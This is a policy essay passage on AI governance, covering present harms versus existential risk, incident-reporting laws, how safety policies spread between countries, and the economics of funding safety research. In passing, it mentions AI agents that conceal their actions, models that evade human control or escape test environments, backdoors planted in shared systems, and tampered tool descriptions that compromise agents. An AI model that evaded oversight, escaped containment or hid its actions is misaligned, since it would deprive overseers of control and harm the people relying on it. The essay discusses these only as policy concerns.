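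The case also depends on the definition of existential risk. A permanent surveillance state is the most direct link between a present harm and an existential catastrophe, but only if the term covers more than extinction. Swoboda and colleagues use it mainly for extinction, so this link is much weaker on their definition.

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) argues that present harms could together cause an existential catastrophe. She distinguishes "decisive" risk, in which a superintelligent AI causes a sudden disaster, from "accumulative" risk, in which many smaller disruptions weaken society until a shock causes irreversible collapse.

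She illustrates accumulative risk with a story set in 2040. Deepfakes have made public debate almost impossible and surveillance has destroyed trust in governments. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 percent of the jobs that existed before 2025. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off electricity across three continents. Financial markets crash, people riot, and disinformation makes it harder to restore order. Governments are too busy with their own crises to cooperate, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

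The story is plausible up to the last step, where the collapse becomes permanent. To the objection that earlier civilisations collapsed without ending humanity, Kasirzadeh replies that the world is now far more interconnected, and that Covid-19 showed how quickly a crisis in one region can disrupt economies everywhere. But countries recovered from Covid-19, in part because they could use the same connections to share research and vaccines. So while the pandemic is good evidence that shocks spread fast, it is much weaker evidence that they become irreversible.

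Kasirzadeh recommends different institutions for the two types of risk. For decisive risk she wants central oversight of advanced AI, similar to the controls on nuclear weapons. For accumulative risk she wants a network of bodies that monitor particular sectors and share what they find, as financial regulators do when they watch for a banking crisis. The two approaches would complement each other, but a government would have to pay for both.

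Defending work on present harms this way also carries a risk. If officials value the work only because it prevents collapse, they may neglect people whose suffering threatens nobody else. Someone who loses a job offer because of a biased algorithm deserves a remedy even if that bias poses no danger to civilisation.

### Common causes

Brauner and Chan (2023) argue in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* that present harms and existential risk often have the same causes. They were responding to the complaint that the extinction statement of May 2023 distracted from present harms. Both had volunteered to help write the statement and collect signatures for it.

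One cause of both present harms and existential risk is that developers don't know how to make AI systems reliably do what they intend. An American health system wanted to direct care to the patients who needed it most, and its algorithm used past spending as a measure of need. Because the country had spent less on Black patients, the algorithm discriminated against them. Brauner and Chan fear that a much more capable system with a badly chosen goal could pursue it at humanity's expense.

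The other cause is pressure to use AI before anyone has checked it properly, combined with weak accountability. The Dutch tax authority replaced human judgment with AI risk profiles to improve efficiency. It wrongly accused tens of thousands of families of fraud, demanded large repayments and pushed them into poverty.

Brauner and Chan propose four remedies: public oversight of the computing power and data that AI companies use, independent audits, human control over critical decisions, and more spending on safety and social effects. They accept that work on the two kinds of risk sometimes differs. In the health-care example, the designers could replace spending with a more direct measure of illness, but no such simple correction exists for an AI agent that conceals what it is doing. An auditor looking for discrimination needs records of how a system treated different groups of people, while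 one testing whether a model would evade human control needs access to the model and a secure place to test it. One law could require both audits, but the government would still have to hire two kinds of specialist.

### Policies that serve both concerns, and policies that don't

A duty to report AI incidents would serve both concerns. A law could require companies and public bodies to tell a regulator whenever an AI system causes serious harm or nearly does. A hospital would have to report that its software had underestimated how ill some patients were, and an AI developer would have to report that a model had escaped its test environment. The same regulator could investigate both reports and warn others who use similar systems. As it handled more discrimination cases, it would get better at handling reports of every kind, including those of agents that evade control.

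The law would have to define "incident" carefully. A model breaking into another company's computers is an event that somebody can report, but discrimination may show up only when somebody compares thousands of decisions and finds that one group did worse. If the law covered only deaths, injuries and break-ins, it would miss most discrimination, and the policy would no longer serve both concerns.

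By contrast, a rule that covers only very large training runs can miss present harms. Suppose a law requires safety tests only for models whose training took more than 10²⁶ calculations, the general threshold for reporting in Biden's 2023 order. It would not apply to a program that ranks job applicants and took 10¹⁸ calculations to train, a hundred million times fewer, even if the program discriminated against women. Newsom gave a related reason for vetoing the California bill, saying it concentrated on the largest models and overlooked smaller, specialised ones that could be just as disruptive.

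Even if the hiring program were built on a frontier model, the law might not help. The developer would have to test whether the model could assist with hacking or biological weapons, but nobody would have to check how the employer used it to choose staff. A law against discriminatory hiring tools, in turn, would not cover an AI agent that broke out of a laboratory.

Governments can therefore pursue both concerns without paying for everything twice. They can share reporting systems, investigators and legal powers to demand information. They can't share most tests, and they have to write some rules separately. One concern is most likely to crowd out the other in that separate work.

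### Attempts at a truce

Researchers were trying to reconcile the two camps well before the warnings of 2023. In *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence*, Baum (2018) called them "presentists" and "futurists" and thought the dispute should instead be between people who develop AI out of intellectual interest and people who develop it to benefit society.

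In *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2019) argued that the near-term and long-term camps needed each other. Policies and collaborations that begin now could shape what happens much later, so people who worry about the distant future should care about them. People who study present problems could use the long-term camp's forecasting and contingency planning.

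In *Bridging the Gap*, Stix and Maas (2021) asked how people could cooperate without settling their differences. They borrowed constitutional law's idea of an "incompletely theorized agreement", in which people agree on what to do while disagreeing about why. It is meant for cases where a practical problem is urgent and the underlying dispute is unlikely to be resolved soon. One of their precedents is the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. They thought the two camps in AI policy could agree on limits on military uses or measures against disinformation. One camp might support measures against disinformation to protect voters at the next election, and the other to preserve society's ability to reason together in a future crisis.

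They also warned that if researchers treat policymakers' attention as zero-sum, officials may start to see them as rival interest groups and listen to neither. They wrote that a public quarrel in 2003 turned the field of nanotechnology into a caricature. By contrast, the scientists who opposed anti-missile defences in the 1950s and 1960s agreed on concrete goals and helped bring about a 1972 treaty limiting them.

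Stix and Maas saw three weaknesses in their proposal. An agreement may break down when AI changes, because nobody has worked out its limits. It may also cut short a debate that would have led both sides to a better policy. And people may agree only on a principle too vague to commit anyone to anything, such as that companies should develop AI responsibly.

Few published papers try to connect AI ethics and AI safety. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) examined 3,555 papers from the two fields, using a language model to score how each one dealt with the other field. It classed 95.4 percent as disengaged from the other field. Of the remaining 163 papers, 72 put the two fields' concerns side by side without really connecting them, 59 tried to connect them, and 32 attacked or dismissed the other field. Ethics papers were more than four times as likely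 as safety papers to be in this last group.

The 95.4 percent figure probably reflects specialisation more than hostility, since a technical paper on software errors counts as disengaged even if its author is not hostile to anyone. The 59 connecting papers are more informative. Many dealt with whose values an AI system should follow, but none dealt with making systems robust against attack, a subject that appeared in about a fifth of the disengaged papers.

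Researchers also tend to work with people in their own field. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) studied 6,442 conference papers and found that 83.1 percent of collaborations stayed within safety or within ethics. Five percent of papers accounted for more than 85 percent of the links between the fields. But about half of the authors with at least two papers had used the vocabulary of both fields, so researchers' interests are less divided than their collaborations.

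This suggests that governments can't count on researchers to combine the two concerns unprompted. A ministry that wants a test for both discrimination and dangerous capabilities will probably have to commission it. But none of this shows that one field takes resources from the other.

### Whether present harms crowd out preparation for disaster

If attention is limited, urgent present harms could also crowd out preparation for rarer and larger ones. Present harms have victims who can sue, speak to journalists and vote, while an engineered pandemic that has not happened has no victims to do so. Evidence is also stronger for some present harms, as Bengio and colleagues found, so a ministry that funds only what it can document will tend to fund those first.

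Swoboda and colleagues' defence of existential-risk talk partly supports this worry. They say that politicians keep working on present problems because they face elections, and companies because they care about their brands. Those motives give them much less reason to prepare for a disaster that may come after the next election or not at all.

Price describes how this can go wrong inside an organisation. The space shuttle *Challenger* exploded in 1986 because cold weather had stiffened the seals on its booster rockets. Engineers at the company that made the boosters had foreseen the danger, and the day before the launch they argued for hours against launching. The harm from a delay was immediate and certain, while the explosion was only a possibility. One NASA manager asked, "When do you want me to launch—next April?" The company's managers overruled their engineers, and seven people died.

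Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen cite a broader example from Covid-19, when some writers warned that governments absorbed in the emergency might neglect climate change and nuclear proliferation. Those writers did not measure what governments did. The *International AI Safety Report* shifted in the opposite direction when it dropped bias and privacy, which are present harms.

For incident reporting, Richards and colleagues may be right that putting known harms first takes nothing away from work against extinction. But if a ministry moves its only biosecurity specialist from testing AI models to investigating deepfakes, nobody is left to run the biosecurity tests. To find out how often this happens, researchers would have to look at what governments cut after a scandal about a present harm and after a warning about extinction.

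## The case that one country's safety research draws others in

A government's research on frontier AI may also change what other governments do. Hauke Hillebrandt made an early version of this argument in the forum post *UK PM* (2023), after Britain announced £100 million (about $125 million) for a Foundation Model Taskforce, which later became the UK institute. He hoped this would start a "race to the top", in which governments competed to do more for AI safety. Each country has a reason to hold back because it benefits from safety research that others pay for, but he thought rivalry might overcome this.

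Hillebrandt's precedent was the United States' criticism of Germany for spending less than 2 percent of its gross domestic product (GDP) on defence, to which Germany had replied that the United States should first spend 0.7 percent of its national income on aid. He suggested doing something similar for AI by publishing articles that praised Britain's spending and urged other countries to follow. He also wanted people to quote the prime minister's words about safety, to make it harder for the government to spend the money on something else.

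The UK government's original announcement promised to develop "safe and reliable use" of AI, but also to keep Britain globally competitive. The forum post *The UK government has recently made some big investments in AI* concluded that economic growth was the main motive. A minister in another country who drew the same conclusion might respond by funding more powerful models, which would start a race in AI capabilities rather than safety research.

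### What the defence and aid targets achieved

NATO's defence ministers agreed on the 2 percent guideline in 2006, and heads of government pledged to meet it in 2014, after Russia annexed Crimea. Figures from NATO (2025) show that three allies met the target in 2014 and seven in 2022. Over those eight years, the combined spending of Canada and the European allies rose only from 1.40 to 1.63 percent of GDP. It then rose to an estimated 2.27 percent in 2025, when every ally reported reaching 2 percent. Defense News' *NATO says all allies to meet 2% defense spending target this year* (2025) attributes the increases to Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine and to criticism from President Trump.

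The 2 percent target itself also seems to have mattered. Spain's defense spending rose from 1.43 percent of GDP to exactly 2.00 percent in a single year, and Belgium's rose from 1.29 to 2.00. NATO's estimates put twelve allies between 2.00 and 2.03 percent in 2025. Their armies and distances from Russia differ so much that they would hardly have ended up so close together if each had budgeted only for its own military needs.

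The aid target has a worse record. In 1969 an international commission proposed that rich countries give 0.7 percent of their national income in aid by 1975, or by 1980 at the latest, according to the OECD's *The 0.7% ODA/GNI target*. The United Nations adopted the figure the next year. Most donors missed both dates, and in 2005 the European Union's members set themselves a new deadline of 2015. Devex's *Donors unlikely to meet 0.7 percent aid target, but does it matter?* says that the United States and Switzerland never accepted the target. In 2025 the main donor countries gave 0.26 percent of their combined income, and only Denmark, Luxembourg, Norway and Sweden exceeded 0.7 percent, according to the OECD's *Preliminary official development assistance levels in 2025* (2026).

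Britain met the aid target from 2013 to 2020 and wrote it into law in 2015. It then cut aid to 0.5 percent, and it plans to reach 0.3 percent by 2027. The government is making the latest cut to free money for defence, according to the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Statistics on International Development* (2026). Britain therefore made progress on one of Hillebrandt's two targets by taking money from the other.

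The two sides in his example also fared differently. Germany's defence spending reached 2 percent of GDP in 2024, whereas American aid fell by 56.9 percent in 2025. Germany had a war nearby and depended on the United States for protection, but it had no similar leverage to make the United States give more aid. A target for AI safety research would probably work more like the aid target, unless an AI disaster frightened governments or a powerful country tied something they wanted to their spending.

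A distant deadline can also encourage delay, because ministers can take credit for a promise that their successors will have to pay for. NATO's members have until 2035 to reach a new target of 5 percent, but NATO (2026) says they must submit annual plans and will review progress in 2029, a schedule the aid target lacked.

Governments would also have to agree on what counts as safety research. Without a strict definition, a government could meet a target by relabelling work it already funds, such as making factory robots more reliable. Similarly, international aid rules let a donor country count the cost of supporting refugees within its own borders during their first year, and this made up 18.3 percent of British aid in 2025.

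### Four ways a policy can spread

The targets are examples of deliberate pressure, but governments also influence one another in other ways. Simmons, Dobbin and Garrett (2006), in *Introduction*, set out four mechanisms of policy diffusion: learning, imitation (which they call "emulation"), competition and pressure (which they call "coercion"). Unless evidence shows diffusion, they assume that governments decide independently, even when a dozen act in the same year.

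Learning means a government changes its beliefs because of what happened elsewhere. Suppose a finance ministry thinks there is a 30 percent chance that government testing finds dangers that companies miss. British testers then find one. If the ministry thinks such a discovery is three times as likely if testing works than if it doesn't, its estimate should rise to about 56 percent. That might be enough to justify a small institute. If learning drives the spread of safety research, new programmes should follow documented successes and become rarer after failures.

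Governments can also learn the wrong lesson. Simmons and colleagues describe a study of rich countries that cut public employment in the 1980s and 1990s. These countries responded to evidence that cuts helped the economy, but largely discounted evidence that bigger public sectors helped it. Governments that already favor AI testing might likewise remember the flaws testers found and overlook the ones they missed.

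A government that imitates others cares much more about who adopted a policy than about whether it worked. It might found an AI safety institute because Britain and the United States have one, and copy the name and the list of risks without asking which risks matter most at home. Some of these institutes would do little. Simmons and colleagues report that many countries ratified treaties on welfare rights, but only developed countries then spent more on welfare.

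A policy can spread from one country to others because they compete for money and jobs. Developing countries, for example, were much more likely to sign treaties protecting foreign investors once their main rivals for investment had signed them. With AI, a country might pay for safety research to attract scientists and company laboratories. Competition often discourages regulation, because a company can move to a country with weaker rules, but a publicly funded laboratory imposes no costs on companies. Competition should therefore favour safety research more than safety law.

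Pressure ranges from military threats and conditions on loans to a powerful country's influence over which ideas others take seriously. To show that pressure caused a policy, researchers have to identify who applied it, establish that they wanted the policy, and trace how they influenced the government that adopted it. *Policy Diffusion* distinguishes pressure from the other ways policies spread because, under pressure, a powerful country or organisation enforces the policy. A country that controls advanced chips or AI models could make access to them conditional on safety research. Britain has much less to withhold, so it would have to rely mostly on persuasion.

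These mechanisms are hard to tell apart because all of them can lead neighbouring governments to adopt similar policies. In *The Mechanisms of Policy Diffusion*, Shipan and Volden (2008) tried to separate them by studying three kinds of anti-smoking law in the 675 largest American cities between 1975 and 2000. They measured imitation by whether a city's nearest larger neighbour already had the law, learning by the share of the state's population already living under such laws, and competition by how many people lived in nearby places without them, where smokers could spend their money instead.

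Shipan and Volden first estimated that a city was three times as likely to adopt a law in a given year if its larger neighbour had one. Once they accounted for the other mechanisms, the estimated effect of imitation shrank to less than half its original size, mainly because some of the apparent imitation was learning. Larger cities learned more and imitated less. A larger neighbour's law raised the odds of adoption by 59 percent in a city of 50,000 people and by 34 percent in a city of 500,000. The effect of imitation also fell by nearly half within two years, while the effects of learning and competition lasted longer.

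If AI policy works the same way, large countries will look for evidence that safety research is useful, and small ones will be more likely to copy a leader. Countries that merely imitate Britain would probably do so soon after its institute appears. A burst of new institutes followed by a long pause would therefore suggest imitation, while a steady increase as research produced results would suggest learning.

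The smoking study also found that when a state passed a law overriding local smoking rules, the odds that a city would adopt its own fell by 94 percent. A powerful government that disliked AI safety research could similarly discourage its allies from funding it.

The exact figures can't be applied to countries, which are far fewer and differ more from one another than American cities do. Shipan and Volden's measure of learning would also be hard to use. It captures only the opportunity to learn, which they thought was a reasonable substitute for learning itself because studies had shown that anti-smoking laws worked and cities seldom repealed them. AI safety research has a much shorter record, and governments disagree about how to judge its success.

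### What a leading country can offer

A leading country can make it easier for other countries to start their own safety research. If it publishes its testing software for free, a new institute doesn't have to write its own. Trained staff can take their skills to another government, and others could learn from the more than 100 technical staff the AI Security Institute has recruited. A small country has little to offer an AI company in return for access to its models before release, but it may be able to join a test that a larger partner has already negotiated.

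Summits bring together the officials who would have to run the work. Simmons and colleagues cite research on American states that found policies spread more where officials had closer contact. A summit can also give ministers a reason to promise money, since the host will expect them to announce something.

Shared grant funds let partners contribute without setting up their own institutes. The UK institute's Alignment Project began in July 2025 with more than £15 million. Its partners included Canada's AI safety institute, the Canadian research organisation CIFAR, the philanthropic organisation Schmidt Sciences, Amazon Web Services and Anthropic, according to PM Global's *UK Leads New Global Initiative to Ensure AI Safety and Alignment* (2025). OpenAI and Microsoft joined later, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*.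 The fund offers researchers up to £1 million, computing power and advice from the institute's specialists.

The Alignment Project is better evidence of influence on funders than on states. A state that follows Britain might create an institute, give it a budget and pass a law. A funding agency can act with much less political support, by inviting proposals on AI safety or appointing reviewers who understand the subject. A British research council might start funding alignment work because the UK institute has shown that good scientists will apply. An agency in another country might do the same even if its ministers have no interest in AI safety.

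Influence on agencies is therefore easier to achieve, but it may also be easier to reverse when a programme ends or a director leaves. It doesn't necessarily increase total spending. A foundation that contributes £2 million to a shared fund may have taken the money from its own grants for similar research. To measure the leader's effect, researchers would need to know what each partner would have spent without the fund.

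Hillebrandt's own example of another funder was the US National Science Foundation, which had already announced $20 million for AI safety research. The campaign he was proposing could not have prompted that funding.

### A joint research project and the "London effect"

A leading country could invite others into a joint project instead of hoping that they will start their own research. In *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) proposed an "AI Safety Project" similar to CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, and ITER, the international nuclear fusion project. It would hire leading researchers and engineers and give them large amounts of computing power and access to advanced models. Because countries differ in how seriously they take AI risk, Ho and colleagues expected the most concerned governments, such as those of the United States and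 Britain, to begin the project with AI companies and civil society groups.

Other countries would join the project later, so that its research influenced how developers around the world built AI. The project would publish its safety findings, but members could jointly own its other inventions or license them cheaply. These rights would give governments a reason to join that published research alone does not.

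The proposal has two main difficulties. First, the project might take safety researchers away from the companies that build frontier models, where they can see problems early. Ho and colleagues suggested letting company researchers hold posts in both places. Second, companies might refuse to share their models, because someone with full access could copy them. But many evaluations only require sending a model questions, and researchers who study a model's inner workings could often use older ones. Several of the paper's authors worked at Google DeepMind or OpenAI, so they understood these concerns but also had an interest in how the project would treat companies. Ho and colleagues left open whether the project would be the best way to advance safety research.

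*Tony Blair Institute AI safety work* describes a plan that would begin with Britain building a national laboratory, called Sentinel, to study and test safe AI. Sentinel would become the "brain" of both a British and an international regulator.

A country can also influence safety abroad through its own laws. Caputo, Belfield and colleagues (2024), in *International Governance through Domestic Law in the Forthcoming UK Frontier AI Bill*, reported on an expert meeting about a bill the British government was then preparing. They hoped for a "London effect", in which British law would change what companies do elsewhere. If Britain required developers to test whether a model could help users make biological weapons, an American company that wanted to sell in Britain might run the test once and release the same safer model everywhere, because maintaining a separate British version would cost more.

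The company could also leave Britain out. The London effect depends on how much the British market is worth compared with the cost of complying, so rules that require a few tests are more likely to spread this way than rules that delay a release by months. Caputo and colleagues proposed that Britain offer free evaluations and safety certificates as an incentive to developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. They also wanted Britain to rely on foreign regulators' assurances where possible, while keeping the power to act in an emergency.

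The London effect could make AI safer abroad without any other government changing its policy, so it would not itself be policy diffusion. Diffusion might follow if companies that already met the British rules stopped opposing similar laws in their own countries. Even then, other countries would be adopting safety requirements and might still leave the underlying research to Britain.

### Bletchley and China

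Supporters of British leadership often point to China, which attended the Bletchley summit in November 2023. Singer (2024) wrote in *How the UK Should Engage China at AI's Frontier* that concern about catastrophic risks had grown in China's AI community "since Bletchley", and that Chinese leaders repeatedly praised the summit. Premier Li Qiang and Foreign Minister Wang Yi had called for measures to prevent a loss of human control. In 2024 a major Communist Party plan called for a body to regulate AI safety, which it linked to national security. A study guide to the plan, which President Xi Jinping helped to edit, repeated the link.

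But Chinese officials were concerned about controlling AI before the Bletchley summit. In September 2021 a government expert committee published ethical norms that said AI must always remain under human control. Xi announced a Global AI Governance Initiative with the same requirement on 18 October 2023, two weeks before the summit. Britain had announced the summit in June, so China may have timed the initiative with it in mind, but the 2021 norms came well before that announcement. Chinese scientists had also signed the extinction statement in May 2023.

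Bletchley therefore did not introduce China's government to the idea that people might lose control of AI, but it may have made the subject more prominent and given Chinese officials who already cared about it a stronger case at home. Singer himself writes that "it's not just Bletchley", and the rapid improvement of AI models could have caused much of the same concern without a summit.

The Chinese documents are also hard to interpret because the word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security". A call for AI *anquan* may refer to loss of control, cyberattacks or content that threatens the party's authority. To show that Bletchley changed Chinese policy, researchers would need to find specific proposals or research programmes that Chinese officials took from the summit and had not already planned.

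## The case that other countries will not follow, or will follow only in name

Anyone can use published safety research. If the UK institute works out how to stop a model from helping someone make a pathogen, a developer in Brazil can read the paper and apply the method, even though Brazil's government paid nothing for it. Brazil's finance ministry might then decide that the country doesn't need its own programme, although supporters of British leadership hope the published research will help Brazil start one.

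### Safety research as a public good

Economists call something a public good if one person's use of it leaves no less for others and nobody can exclude people who did not pay. Published methods meet both conditions, but *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) points out that the computing power, research funding and specialist staff needed to produce them are limited. When a researcher moves from Ottawa to London, Ottawa loses her, even though people there can still read her papers.

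Free-riding means spending less on a public good because someone else provides it. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that companies probably do too little exploratory safety research, because it costs a lot upfront and much of the benefit goes to others. It proposes public grants as part of the remedy. A government can raise taxes to pay for grants within its own country, but sharing the expense between countries is much harder because, as the research group AI Impacts (2016) noted, no world government can impose laws on them.

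### A worked example

Suppose two countries each have £120 million to divide between safety research and everything else. Each scores the outcome by multiplying the money it has left by the total that both spend on research. If the first country spends £*a* million and the second spends £*b* million, the first country's score is (120 − *a*) × (*a* + *b*).

When the first country spends another million on research, it loses a million of other spending, worth *a* + *b*, and gains a million of research, worth 120 − *a*. It does best when these two values are equal, so its best reply to the other country's contribution, *b*, is *a* = (120 − *b*) ÷ 2. The same rule applies to the second country.

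| Situation | First country spends | Second country spends | Total | First country's score | Second country's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both decide at the same time | 40 | 40 | 80 | 6,400 | 6,400 |
| First country commits to 60 | 60 | 30 | 90 | 5,400 | 8,100 |
| First country moves first and serves only itself | 0 | 60 | 60 | 7,200 | 3,600 |
| Both agree on what is best for them jointly | 60 | 60 | 120 | 7,200 | 7,200 |

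If both countries decide at the same time, each spends 40. Both would be better off if each spent 60, but neither would spend that much without an enforceable agreement, because a country that expects the other to spend 60 does best by spending 30.

A generous leader that commits to 60 spends 20 more than before but raises total research by only 10, because the other country cuts its own budget by 10. A selfish leader takes advantage of the same reaction by spending nothing, knowing that the other country will then spend 60. Total research falls to 60, and the leader ends up as well off as it would be under full cooperation.

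In *System Reliability and Free Riding*, the economist Hal Varian proved a similar result for a system whose reliability depends on everyone's combined effort. If one self-interested party moves first and the other can see what it did, the system may be less reliable than if both had moved at the same time, and it is never more reliable. He concluded that the party with less to gain, relative to its costs, should move first. If the party with more to gain on that measure goes first, it may leave the work to someone who will do less of it. Britain's early lead therefore helps in this model only if Britain actually spends the money.

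People are less calculating than the model assumes. *Sequential versus Simultaneous Contributions to Public Goods* reports a laboratory experiment in which pairs of players contributed less in total when they took turns, as predicted. But some second players punished a stingy first player by giving less than would have been best for themselves, which made first players more generous than predicted. In *Endogenous Move Structure and Voluntary Provision of Public Goods* (2010), players who could choose when to contribute avoided the order in which the keenest person goes first and commits to giving little. Governments might likewise resent a rich country that spends nothing, which would make the selfish outcome less likely. But being willing to punish a country for spending too little does not mean they would match one that spends generously.

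### When the smallest contribution sets the level

The supply of some goods depends on the smallest or largest single contribution rather than on the total. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, called the first case the weakest-link rule and the second the best-shot rule. Varian illustrates the weakest-link rule with a city wall of uneven height, which protects the city only as well as its lowest point.

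If protection in the worked example depends on the smaller of the two contributions, the second country has a reason to match the first. When the leader spends 40, a follower that spends 30 lowers protection for both countries, and one that spends 50 wastes 10. The follower will match the leader up to 60, but above that it would rather keep the money. A leader that understands this spends 60, and the two countries reach the joint optimum without any agreement.

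Moving first also solves a problem of trust. If the countries decide at the same time, they can get stuck at any equal level from 0 to 60, because neither gains by spending more alone. Varian shows that if one country decides first, they reach the best of these outcomes. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, had players contribute in turn and confirmed the prediction that people free-ride least under the weakest-link rule and most under the best-shot rule.

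But a leader can't make a follower spend more than it wants to. If the second country would never spend more than 20, the first gains nothing by spending more than 20. Varian found that such systems become less reliable as more parties join, since the least willing member is likely to be less willing in a larger group, and almost two hundred countries could host an AI developer.

### Which parts of safety research fit which rule

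Published methods mostly follow the best-shot rule, because someone has to invent a technique only once. Blomquist and colleagues put breakthroughs in this category, such as new ways to prove mathematically how a system will behave. AI Impacts compared technical safety research with defending the Earth from an asteroid, which one capable country might do for its own sake. If the larger contribution sets the level of protection in the worked example, a follower does best to spend nothing when the leader spends 60. One willing country is enough to supply the research, which is encouraging, but the others then have little reason to follow.

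The best-shot rule fits imperfectly because total effort matters too. Nobody knows in advance which method will work, so several teams trying different approaches are more likely to succeed than one. Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, warns of a research "monoculture" in which institutes avoid duplicating one another's work and nobody catches a mistake.

It is harder for a country to rely on others for testing. British testers can publish a method for measuring whether a model helps with hacking, but they are unlikely to check how a model advises patients in Swahili or behaves inside Kenya's electricity grid. Kenya would have to run those tests itself or go without. Free software from abroad makes such tests cheaper, but they are still necessary, so testing is the area where other countries are most likely to follow a leader.

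Security against the least careful developer comes closest to the weakest-link rule. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) gives the example of a server that supplies tools to AI agents. If an attacker tampers with the server's descriptions of those tools, every agent that connects to it is compromised, so it is not enough for the largest companies to be careful. In a House of Commons debate (Hansard, *Artificial Intelligence*), the MP Anneliese Dodds complained that the UK institute's analysis of models before release had not prevented the chatbot Grok from producing over three million sexualised images.

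Even here, matching makes sense only for a country that suffers from its own carelessness. A country that hosts a reckless developer may collect the taxes and jobs while most of the damage happens abroad. The economist Scott Barrett, whose classification AI Impacts used, has a separate category for goods that depend on countries refraining from an action such as nuclear proliferation. AI Impacts put restraint in a race to build superintelligence in this category and thought it much harder to secure than technical research. Bengio and colleagues also expect countries to be less willing to accept safety measures that slow their AI development if they think others are not taking similar measures.

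### Leading by example

In the worked example, both countries know what safety research is worth. In reality, many governments doubt that frontier AI is dangerous, though a leading country might change their minds. *Toward an Economic Theory of Leadership* (Hermalin, 1998) asks how a leader can persuade people who are free to ignore her and have reason to suspect that she is misleading them. A leader who benefits from other people's work has an incentive to exaggerate its value, so her words are weak evidence. Her own work is better evidence because it takes her time and effort.

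Suppose the second country thinks safety research is useless and spends nothing, while the first knows it is useful and spends 60. If the first country's spending convinces the second that the research is useful, the second's best response is to spend 30, which raises the total from 60 to 90. The second country still free-rides to some extent, but it spends more than it would have without the first country's example.

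Potters and colleagues (2005) similarly predicted that charitable donors who know little about a cause will copy one who is well informed. *Leadership in Teams* tested Hermalin's theory in an experiment and found that leading by example worked, but more because followers reciprocated the leader's effort than because they learned from it. Reciprocity may be weaker between finance ministries than between people in a laboratory.

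Spending is also a convincing signal that a government believes in the danger only if a government that did not believe in it would not have spent the money. The AI Security Institute says its budget is £66 million a year, a small sum for the British state, and a government that cared only about economic growth might have spent a similar amount to attract AI companies.

### The objection that "safety" money feeds an AI race

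When Hillebrandt praised the British taskforce in 2023, one reader asked why he was so positive, since Britain seemed to be paying to join an arms race for powerful AI and using the word "safety" as cover. The UK government's announcement, *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce*, gave some grounds for this suspicion. Ministers planned to invest the money in "foundation model infrastructure and public service procurement", and wanted Britain to have "sovereign capabilities" in such models. They also promised to make Britain a standard bearer for AI safety.

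Hillebrandt agreed that the announcement read badly, and said this was why people should press the government to keep its word on safety. He pointed out that Ian Hogarth, the investor who was to lead the taskforce, had warned that unregulated AI could bring about the "obsolescence or destruction of the human race". He also argued that if the money did end up advancing AI capabilities, it would hardly matter, because $125 million was only about half a percent of the $21 billion going into companies trying to build human-level AI that year. His critic replied that Sam Altman, who ran OpenAI, had also shown awareness of the dangers.

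Hillebrandt's arithmetic gives good reason to doubt that the money itself would speed up AI. The same $125 million was six times what the US National Science Foundation had announced for safety research, so it could do much more for safety than for capabilities. But the arithmetic doesn't reduce the worry about how rival governments would react to a British bid for leadership in AI.

In mid-2023 it was unclear which side was right. Ho and colleagues thought the UK taskforce might become an international effort on safety research, or might even develop frontier AI. That June, the UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce* quoted Prime Minister Rishi Sunak on building leadership in "AI safety and development".

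The taskforce turned towards safety, a shift in emphasis that Viscount Camrose, then a minister, later acknowledged to a UK parliamentary committee. He said much of the government's effort had gone into the taskforce, the institute and the Bletchley summit. Besides testing models, the institute now studies alignment and how to control AI systems that may be misaligned. A £5 million fund offers outside researchers up to £200,000 per project for work on problems such as misuse and human oversight, according to SC Magazine UK's *Government Offers AI Development Research Fund*. The technology secretary, Peter Kyle (2025), listed the institute's concerns in a letter to a Commons committee about its new name. They were chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse.

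So the critic was largely wrong about what the taskforce would become. He was closer to right about the government as a whole, which pays for AI development through other budgets. In June 2026, a minister told the House of Lords that Britain was investing £1.6 billion in sovereign AI, of which £500 million would go directly into British AI companies and £1.1 billion into a hardware plan (Hansard, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Even if ministers spread this over ten years, the yearly amount would be more than twice the institute's annual budget. A foreign government following Britain's example could copy either the safety institute or the investment in AI development.

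Money that goes only to safety research can still advance capabilities. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgments of its answers. Researchers developed it as a safety technique, but it also made models perform better. Blomquist and colleagues call this the "safety-capability paradox". In their view, governments can separate some work, such as shutdown mechanisms and incident response procedures, fairly cleanly from capabilities, but alignment research is much harder to separate.

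### What rival countries will share

Rivals have cooperated on dangerous technology before. In the early 1960s, the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for devices that prevent unauthorised people from detonating a nuclear weapon. Bucknall and colleagues explain that both countries wanted to avoid an accidental war, and that the devices were simple enough to describe without revealing how the weapons worked.

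AI safety research is often hard to share safely. Bucknall and colleagues identify four risks for a country that works with a rival. The work might advance dangerous capabilities everywhere, help the rival catch up, expose national secrets, or let the rival sabotage shared systems, for example by hiding a backdoor in the software. To test whether AI could shut down a country's electricity grid, researchers may need to know the grid's weaknesses, which no government would reveal to a rival.

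They judged the most promising areas for cooperation to be verification, such as a way to check how much computing power a country used to train a model, and shared protocols, such as a common definition of an AI incident. Joint evaluations and shared infrastructure seemed harder, which is awkward for AI safety institutes because evaluations are their main work.

University researchers face fewer obstacles to working across borders than governments do. China overtook Britain in 2017 as the largest source of foreign co-authors for American researchers, and Bucknall and colleagues found that it still held that position. But most American papers on AI safety had no foreign co-authors.

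### Secrecy about test results

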